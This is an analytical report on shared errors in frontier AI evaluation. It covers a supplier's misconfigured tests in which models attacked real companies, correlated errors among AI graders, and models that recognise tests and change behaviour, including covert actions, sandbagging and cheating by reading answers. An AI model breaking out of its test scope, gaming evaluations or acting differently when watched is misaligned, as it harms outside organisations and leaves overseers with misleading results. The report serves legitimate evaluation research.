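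The runs do provide separate evidence about how different models behave. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while the research model stopped. According to Google, Gemini also stopped in all three of its runs. But a single run is weak evidence. When Anthropic restarted the research model from earlier points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

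Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had a common cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents one. He is right about the harm, which depends on the number of break-ins because each organisation has its own damage to repair. The number of faults still matters for judging how reliable testing is.

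Irregular did not publish a total for either. It wrote that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers, but Google did not confirm its case until about a month later. Anyone relying on the August post would have counted three affected companies instead of four.

### Whether the test scores were also wrong

Letting a model reach systems outside the test is a containment failure. A measurement error is a score that misstates what the model can do. Incidents from the same summer show that the two don't always occur together:

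| Test | Did a model act on systems outside the test? | Was a score wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for the four companies | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI's test, attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI counted runs that used the stolen answers |
| AISI's test with 19 unauthorised actions | Yes | No error reported |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | It only read a site that the sandbox allowed | Yes, if Frontier counted the copied answers |

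Frontier Security, an American testing company, ran Kimi K3 on benchmark software from AISI. According to ComplexDiscovery, the sandbox allowed access to a website that stored the benchmark's public code, and the model read the answers there instead of solving the task. The model didn't break into anything, but its answers couldn't be used to measure its ability.

The open connection in Irregular's tests could have raised a model's scores by letting it find tools or advice online, or lowered them by letting it spend time on the wrong target. Each of the Anthropic runs that ended in an incident involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a tester ran a task ten times and the model targeted a real company in four of those runs without returning to find the flag, its success rate could not exceed 60%, however capable it was.

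The tasks themselves may also have been flawed. In two of the three July incidents, Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic later added a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests, and acknowledged that it had never tested a cyber exercise that combined this problem with mixed signs about whether the exercise was simulated or real. This suggests that at least one of Irregular's tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended. If several companies used that task, they could all have recorded a false zero, like the testers in the payroll example. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has confirmed that this happened.

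Seven known runs at Anthropic can hardly have shifted an average over thousands of runs. But the internet connection may also have been open in many runs where the model attacked nobody but found something useful online. In their first statements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular gave no corrected scores and didn't say whether any were needed. Irregular could check by running the same models on the same tasks offline and comparing the results.

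The break-ins are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, and they don't show an exceptional cyber ability that the official scores missed. According to Irregular, the real website lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit.

The case proves a shared operational failure, but not that two or more assessors wrongly judged the same model safe. There is no evidence that even Irregular's own verdicts were wrong. The nearest thing to such a mistake was in Anthropic's pre-release audits, which, the company reports, gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as recklessly as it did. But those audits were Anthropic's alone, and Irregular's network settings did not cause them to fail.

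### Who was responsible

Irregular blamed the matching name on human error and described the internet access as unintentional. It also pointed to the conditions of the work, in which a typical job involves thousands of simulations on at least two models, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. Monitoring software is of limited help because it would normally flag most of the behaviour in a cyber test.

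Outside experts disagreed about how hard the problem was. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called blocking internet access a matter of basic control measures. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another company that tests models before release, thought that even testers who follow every best practice probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt has the better argument about the open connection, since the models did not have to defeat any barrier to use it. Fredrikson's point applies better to the Hugging Face attack.

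The developers could also have prevented the incidents. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. It acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the runs live and read the transcripts more thoroughly. It wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

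Anthropic also thought that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's experience is a reason to doubt this, because its agents went outside the range even though the prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. However, AISI had not told the agents what they could use the internet for, so a more complete instruction might have worked better.

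Developers are also responsible for how their models behaved. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). It revised this view in September, after closer study found that its models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had kept pursuing the task despite the risk of harm. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour. The gap between the two models still suggests that training affects how much damage an open connection does.

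The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the four Anthropic incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. That problem explains how the models reached the internet, but not why some carried on and others stopped. Neither Irregular nor its customers have published their contract terms, so it is unknown how the contracts divided responsibility.

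### One repair for four customers

Irregular says it fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. If it first learned of the fault from Anthropic, the repair took less than three days. Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that by 7 August the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

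Because the four companies shared a supplier, one change could protect them all. Irregular told OpenAI and Google about the fault after hearing from Anthropic, so they did not have to find it themselves. If the companies had used four different suppliers, Anthropic's discovery would have given the others a reason to search but would not have shown them where to look. However, this particular fault would then probably have affected only one company. The repair also could not undo the break-ins that had already happened.

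The fix, turning off internet access, may have introduced a new shared measurement error. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Without it, models that depend on online tools may look weaker than they would in an attacker's hands, and all of Irregular's customers would then underestimate their models. Semafor's source says Irregular does not plan to restore access until it has a new process for containing models.

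In the longer term, Irregular also said it will document each test's set-up with the customer, read more transcripts by hand, and recheck invented names before each run. Woodward pointed out that rechecking helps only if the real website appeared after Irregular had designed the test, and the company's explanations left that unclear. He also criticised Irregular for giving no dates, naming no one in charge and setting no criteria by which outsiders could verify the repairs. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, confirmed that Irregular had changed its testing, but she gave no details that would answer his criticism.

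Some of the response extended beyond Irregular. Anthropic set requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said it would review how it and its testers agree on internet access, monitoring and incident reports. On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies advise testers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also recommend restricting connections to an approved list and using independent outside auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

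METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement is with Anthropic, so it does not give METR access to the records of Irregular's other customers. An auditor would need to examine Irregular's environments directly to check whether the shared fix worked for every customer.

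## AI graders and models that recognise tests

Closing one network connection protected all of Irregular's customers. A tester who changes supplier or software may still face two other sources of shared error, both of them AI models. One is the model that grades the results. The other is the model being tested, which may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### How an AI model scores an answer

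If a model has to explain why a virology experiment failed, a program that compares text is of little use, because a right answer can take many forms. An AI grader can score it as follows:

1. The tester writes grading instructions and usually adds a reference answer.
2. The evaluation software puts the instructions, the question and the model's answer into one prompt and sends it to the grader.
3. The grader writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, such as correct or incorrect.
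4. The software finds the verdict in the text and turns it into a score.

Two institutes that write their own instructions and run different software can still use the same grader. If that grader tends to accept harmful answers that open with a warning, as one did in the international multilingual exercise, both institutes will overrate the model's safeguards. Adding more questions won't correct the error, because the grader will make the same mistake on those.

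Graders also read transcripts, the logs of what an agent did, to find cheating that a score doesn't reveal. CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it built an AI transcript reviewer on Inspect. The reviewer's prompt lists the known ways of cheating on the benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has a general category for anything else. It also includes the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Three different AI models read the prompt and, for each kind of cheating they find, return a confidence from 1 to 10, their reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI combines the three models' scores, and its published results cover cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

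Averaging scores can hide a real problem that only one model detects. If one model gives a subtle shortcut a 9 and the other two each give it a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case stays out of the results.

While CAISI was developing the reviewer, staff checked its work by reading the cases it flagged. They refined the rules and saved their own verdicts to reuse in later checks. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, because staff could weed out false alarms but might never see a case that no model had flagged. Staff also read transcripts on which the models disagreed to find unclear rules.

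But disagreement between models can only point to errors they don't share. CAISI's reviewer models raised false alarms on capture-the-flag challenges, where designers hide flags in many different ways. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the benchmark's solutions. Adding another model with the same weakness would not have helped. CAISI calls its reviewers independent, but its description of the tool gives no figure for how often they make the same errors.

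### Several graders, few separate opinions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers.

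When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Errors were also correlated in a smaller experiment in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

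Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than the models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Underrating is the greater risk in a test for dangerous abilities. A new frontier model may well be more capable than the grader, and without a reliable answer key the grader will make it look weaker than it is. Institutes that use the same grader could all report the same reassuring score.

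Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges also favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach. If every question has k options,

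c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

where a₁a₂ is the chance that both are right and the rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. (Strictly, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.) A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42.

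Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, by 51% to 41%. Testers therefore cannot remove this bias just by not letting a model grade itself.

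Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by ability and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers, but did not establish why.

Two studies from 2026 use the formula given earlier for correlated assessors to convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways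 of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. People disagree about some of these items, so not every departure from the human majority is a clear mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Each judge saw two responses to a prompt and chose the better one, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs of responses, the panels performed as follows:

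| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

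The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were the most strongly correlated, even though the models come from three different companies. Their majority vote was also the most accurate. Adding weaker models made the evidence more independent but the vote slightly less accurate, so testers can't choose graders by independence alone. The same three models did less well on 300 pairs from a dataset about safe responses, where their average accuracy was 71%, the correlation between their errors was 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

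If two graders each miss 10% of harmful transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 6% of harmful transcripts would get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Ignoring the correlation also makes comparisons look too certain. In one set of samples, Hossain and colleagues compared better responses with worse ones using ten judges (five open models with two prompts each). The difference was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of responses once.

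Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested graders on logs from dangerous-capability tests, so the correlations on those logs could be higher or lower. The closest evidence comes from the international agent exercise, where two AI graders tended to err in the same direction.

Institutes are also starting to share their methods for reviewing transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build a reviewer. The paper includes case studies with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs and CAISI helped shape. Sharing these methods will probably lead more testers to look for faults in their logs. But if testers copy each other's lists of what to look for, they may all miss the same faults.

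Simple methods such as word searches are crude, but they can catch some faults without sharing a language model's misjudgements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 cyber challenges. Staff who read a sample of failures noticed that one model was refusing tasks. They then counted messages and searched for a stock phrase, and found that the model had not engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts. The success rate alone would have made these refusals look like a lack of ability. AISI also had a language model label messages, but it provisionally treated those labels as accurate and wrote that validating them would be preferable.

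### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Even a perfect grader can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of real cases, but in only 1% of cases where it recognises a test. If it recognises the test 80% of the time, an assessor will measure a rate of 2.8%. Five assessors with equally recognisable tests will all get about 2.8%, whatever software and graders they use, and larger samples will only make them more confident in that figure. An assessor whose test the model recognises just 20% of the time would measure 8.2%. The gap would at least give the others a reason to investigate.

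The size of this error depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Whether the model mentions the test in its reasoning is a separate matter, though such mentions are often the easiest thing to count.

To measure recognition, researchers show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it which are which. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

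Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, revised the method and applied it to 12 models and 13 benchmarks. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest always scored highest. The scores measure what models can do when asked directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

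Counts based on what models write in their reasoning can be much lower. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by lying or secretly sabotaging work. During this training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. In a separate experiment that trained a model's abilities without any safety training, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. Training that doesn't target covert behaviour can therefore also make models mention tests more often.

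The same study found that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added thoughts about testing to a model's reasoning or removed them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes this as proof of a causal link. This finding complicates the study's main result, that training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that better recognition of tests may have distorted these figures. Covert actions would become rarer in tests whether a model had learned to follow the rules or only to spot tests. Apollo Research therefore argues that the reason for a change in behaviour is crucial.

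The rise in spoken recognition was too small to explain the whole improvement. For o3 it was 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every additional mention of a test turned a covert action into an honest one, about 10 points would remain unexplained, assuming the two rates cover comparable cases. The model might have learned the rules, or it might have recognised tests without mentioning them.

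### Which way the error goes

The newest system cards show recognition of tests increasing. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Errors by the AI judge could also affect all four percentages.

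Other developers' models show a similar trend. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often, sometimes without mentioning it, though it showed fewer signs of awareness than GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found that Google's safety report on its newest frontier model showed much higher awareness of being tested, but gave conflicting evidence on whether this had affected the results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. This finding comes from Neo Research, which tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

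Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models did worse in a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in the study, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen carried out and OpenAI published in November 2026. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

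What a model thought the test was for seemed to matter more than whether it recognised the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and that six models is a small sample. But if their explanation is right, assessors who use the same misleading test could all raise the same false alarm.

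OpenAI could make this comparison because it has records of real use. Outside assessors usually lack them, so several could get matching results without being able to tell that the model behaves differently in practice.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on how often Anthropic's models cheated on one task. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a test cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while telling its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that accurately measured how often Fable 5.1 cheats could badly understate the rate for Fable 5.2.

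Models that are better at recognising tests don't always change their behaviour more when tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared how well 37 open models recognised tests, how much their behaviour changed and what their internal states revealed. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. A single score for evaluation awareness is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate a test result is.

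In one experiment, models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models can thus be more careful when the prompt mentions either grading or real consequences. The choice of grader also affected the results. An AI grader found 21 significant effects of such wording among 140 comparisons, while a keyword search found one. Testers who all relied on the keyword search would have agreed that the wording made almost no difference.

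### Whether shared tools make tests easier to recognise

Infobae reports a warning from OpenAI that a test environment can seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. If many testers use that environment, it becomes less informative for all of them at about the same time. This would happen even if sharing did not make the environment easier to recognise, but sharing might do so if models learn to associate a widely used framework or benchmark with testing.

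There is some evidence of such an association for benchmarks. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which a benchmark format and a test purpose did not always occur together. Several models that had seemed good at recognising tests turned out to be responding mostly to the format. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, saw its AUROC fall from 0.676 to 0.508, which is little better than guessing. Benchmarks with a common format could therefore trigger the same reaction in a model whichever tester uses them. But the models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than frontier models have, and the experiment did not compare a widely shared benchmark with a private one.

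The choice of evaluation framework could plausibly affect whether a model recognises a test, but this is untested. Li and colleagues' tool works with any Inspect-compatible test, but they did not study whether Inspect itself affects recognition. METR ran the same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect, but it compared models' time horizons, not their awareness of being tested.

An experiment could run identical tasks and prompts in two frameworks and measure whether the model recognises the test and how it behaves. It could also compare public benchmarks with new private tasks of the same kind. If only the framework made a difference, testers could reduce this shared error by using different software, but that would not help if only the tasks mattered.

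## When sharing is worth its cost and how errors can be kept apart

Separate software, questions and graders take money and specialists' time to build, and may be worse than the ones assessors already share. Building them makes sense only if errors shared across assessors would do more harm than the loss of accuracy.

Some testers would gain more from sharing than from variety. According to surveys cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. A small university group that writes its own sandbox may well test models less accurately than it would with Inspect. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot partly because they reduce the risk of errors in code written for a single project.

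Money is also short. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. The fund could pay for second tests that nobody can afford now, but it would also give many assessors the same funder.

### Three accurate assessors or three different ones

Suppose a regulator can hire one of two groups of three assessors. In the varied group, each assessor builds their own tools and misses 20% of dangers, independently of the others. In the sharing group, from the earlier worked example, better tools reduce each assessor's miss rate to 10%. Of those 10 percentage points, 3 come from a common cause. When that cause is absent, each assessor misses about 7.2% of dangers.

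If a single alarm stops a release, a group misses a danger only when all three assessors miss it:

Varied: 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

Sharing: 3.0%, as in the earlier example

If the regulator acts only on two alarms, a group misses a danger when at least two of its assessors do:

Varied: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

Sharing: 0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.072² × 0.928 + 0.072³) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%

So the varied group is better when one alarm is enough, because only one assessor has to notice the danger. It is worse when the regulator wants two alarms, because a second assessor has to notice the danger too, and each of the others misses one danger in five.

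The decision rule also determines what percentage of dangers the varied assessors could each miss before their group did worse than the sharing group. The limit is 31% with the one-alarm rule and just under 13% with the two-alarm rule.

Less accurate assessors will probably also raise more false alarms. Suppose each varied assessor raises one over 10% of harmless models and each sharing assessor over 5%, all independently. The table adds a third group, in which one varied assessor joins two from the sharing group:

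| Group | Dangers missed, one alarm stops | Dangers missed, two alarms needed | Harmless models stopped, one alarm | Harmless models stopped, two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three varied | 0.8% | 10.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Three sharing | 3.0% | 4.4% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Two sharing, one varied | 0.7% | 6.1% | 18.8% | 1.2% |

Under the one-alarm rule, if 200 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the sharing group would let about 6 dangerous models through and stop 114 harmless ones. The varied group would let fewer than 2 through but stop 217 harmless ones, or about 23 more than the sharing group for each additional dangerous model caught. The mixed group would also let fewer than 2 through but stop only 150 harmless ones, or about 8 more for each additional dangerous model caught. One separate assessor adds as much protection as three, because the other two keep their accuracy.

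The example favors variety because it assumes that the varied assessors' errors are independent. As Eckhardt and Lee showed, separately built tests still tend to fail on the same hard cases. Suppose one danger in ten is so hard to detect that each varied assessor misses it 65% of the time, while each misses the others 15% of the time. Each still misses 20% on average, but 3.05% of dangers are missed by all three, about the same as for the sharing group. The sharing group would probably find those dangers hard too, so its figure would also rise.

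A regulator could respond to a single alarm by investigating instead of stopping the release, just as the gap between the first GSM8K scores led to an investigation. A false alarm would then take some staff time instead of delaying a product, which makes it easier to act on one alarm.

On these numbers, variety is worthwhile when a single alarm has consequences and the separate test is not much worse than the shared one. It is usually not worthwhile for routine comparisons that depend on an average or a majority. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, similarly advises testers with small budgets to work out first which results matter for a decision.

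### Seven measures

Assessors can keep their errors apart, or at least find them, in several ways:

| Measure | Shared error it can reveal | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second implementation of a decisive test | Bugs, poor defaults, misread answers | Faulty questions and wrong assumptions | Engineering, then time to explain any gap |
| Private question sets | Leaked or memorised answers | The authors' blind spots | New questions that outsiders can't correct |
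| Different method for the same danger | A wrong idea of what a score means | A shared threat model or a defective copy of the model | From a few hours of reading to a full laboratory trial |
| Graders of different origin | One grader's habits | Mistakes that most AI models make | Computing and human checks |
| Results fixed before testers compare notes | A pull towards other people's figures | Every fault already in the tests | Some delay |
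| Planted faults | Blind spots for known kinds of fault | Dangers that nobody thought to plant | Convincing cases, kept secret |
| Published list of components | None directly, but it shows readers where reports overlap | Overlap in training and habits of thought | Little money, some loss of secrecy |

### Separate code and separate questions

The institutes' 2024 pilot and METR's comparison of two frameworks are examples of second implementations already in use. Other sciences have more experience with them. In biological modelling, researchers rebuild published models from the equations. *Is a model equivalent to its computer implementation?* (2024) reports that this has often exposed errors, even in widely used models. It also warns that although publishing code has greatly increased reuse of models, people may then treat the program as the main account of the model. This is a reason to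 give a second team implementing an AI test a written description of it and withhold the first team's code until both teams have results.

Meanwhile, developers are asking for more shared software. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of the company's models through Codex, its coding agent, as a "common floor". OpenAI has a good reason to ask, because GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves important information as a long run continues. If several testers used scaffolds without compaction, they would all underestimate the model.

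But if every tester does only the minimum, they will all depend on a scaffold from the company they are assessing. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up for claims about what a model can do, and a fixed set-up for comparisons between models. An evaluator could satisfy both by running Codex first and then its own scaffold. The evaluator should also vary the token budget, because two scaffolds with the same low budget can produce matching scores that are both too low. When AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

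Private questions are widely used. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, and helped write its standard, AEF-1, but SecureBio's own published practices go further. SecureBio says that it keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside, and that it regularly compares models' scores on these tasks with their scores on the rest. If a model got 60% on the ordinary questions and 45% on equally hard holdout questions, a leak would be a likely explanation. SecureBio also puts distinctive pieces of text, called canary strings, into its tests so that it can find leaked copies. It gives developers only overall scores, which makes it harder for them to train for particular tasks.

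Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from correcting them. The audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath found faults in roughly a third or more of the items, and nothing suggests that private sets start out with fewer. As a compromise, CAISI proposes that evaluators share data on a representative subset of tasks and withhold the rest. If readers found a recurring fault in the subset, such as an answer key that rejects valid alternatives, the evaluator could then check the withheld tasks for it.

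### Different methods and different graders

The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's results, making them more robust through methodological independence, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The second use requires that outside assessors be free to choose their own methods.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute plans pilot audits but doesn't mainly intend to be an auditor itself.

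A standard can also specify how to build an evaluation without specifying its content. NIST's August 2026 draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. Two organisations that followed the draft could write quite different questions, though their evaluations would share any gaps in the four stages.

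A second method need not be as expensive as a laboratory trial. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The model had reason to think that high scores might block its deployment or lead the developer to remove some of its abilities, but it still answered correctly. Apollo then read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the sandbagging samples, compared with none in matching samples without the threat. The correct answers therefore don't establish that the model would behave the same way outside a test. Another tester who only repeated the questions would have missed these signs. Apollo could look for them because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning.

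Replacing the evaluator from time to time is another way to bring in new methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation as one safeguard for evaluators who work inside developers, because it can reduce familiarity bias and the risk of capture. A new evaluator with the same training may still use the same methods, and will know less about the developer's systems than the previous one.

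The simplest way to vary graders is to have people check a machine's verdicts. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and excluded those that came from exploiting shortcuts. Rerunning the same scorer, in any framework, would have produced the 13-hour estimate again.

People can't review every answer, but a few human verdicts can correct many from a machine. NAAIMES mentions a statistical technique for this, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

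estimate = (grader's average on all answers) + (human average − grader's average on the checked sample)

Suppose an AI grader accepts 85% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 300, it accepts 84% and human reviewers accept 76%. The corrected estimate is 85% + 76% − 84% = 77%. If the human verdicts are right, this correction removes the grader's average bias, no matter how many other testers use the same grader. Any bias that the reviewers share with the grader will remain. With only 300 checked answers, the estimate has a margin of error of several points.

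It is harder to tell which AI graders have different origins. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among models on Hugging Face and finds that models in the same family have more similar descriptive data than random pairs do, but it doesn't compare their mistakes. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines the code for language models in a widely used Hugging Face library and counts 288 core blocks that one model's code takes from another's. The library's coding conventions explain part of this reuse, so the count is weak evidence about whether the models' designs had a common origin, and weaker evidence about whether they make the same errors.

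Model lineage is therefore a weak basis for choosing graders. The three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' study came from different companies, but their errors were highly correlated. A tester can instead run candidate graders on a few hundred transcripts with trusted human labels and choose two that are accurate and seldom misjudge the same transcripts.

### Fixing results before comparing them

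Comparing scores helps find faults, but doing it too early can also create shared error. NAAIMES tells evaluators to investigate when early results differ substantially from the developer's scores or other published ones. This is a sensible way to notice a badly hosted model, but it also makes testers search harder for bugs when their scores differ from published ones than when they agree.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 50%. A tester who gets 40% looks for a bug, finds that the software cuts off long answers, and fixes it. Another tester's software has the same bug, but its grader also accepts some wrong answers. The two faults cancel out, so this tester gets 50% and has no reason to look for a bug. After a few rounds of this, the remaining faults will mostly be ones that produce scores matching the developer's.

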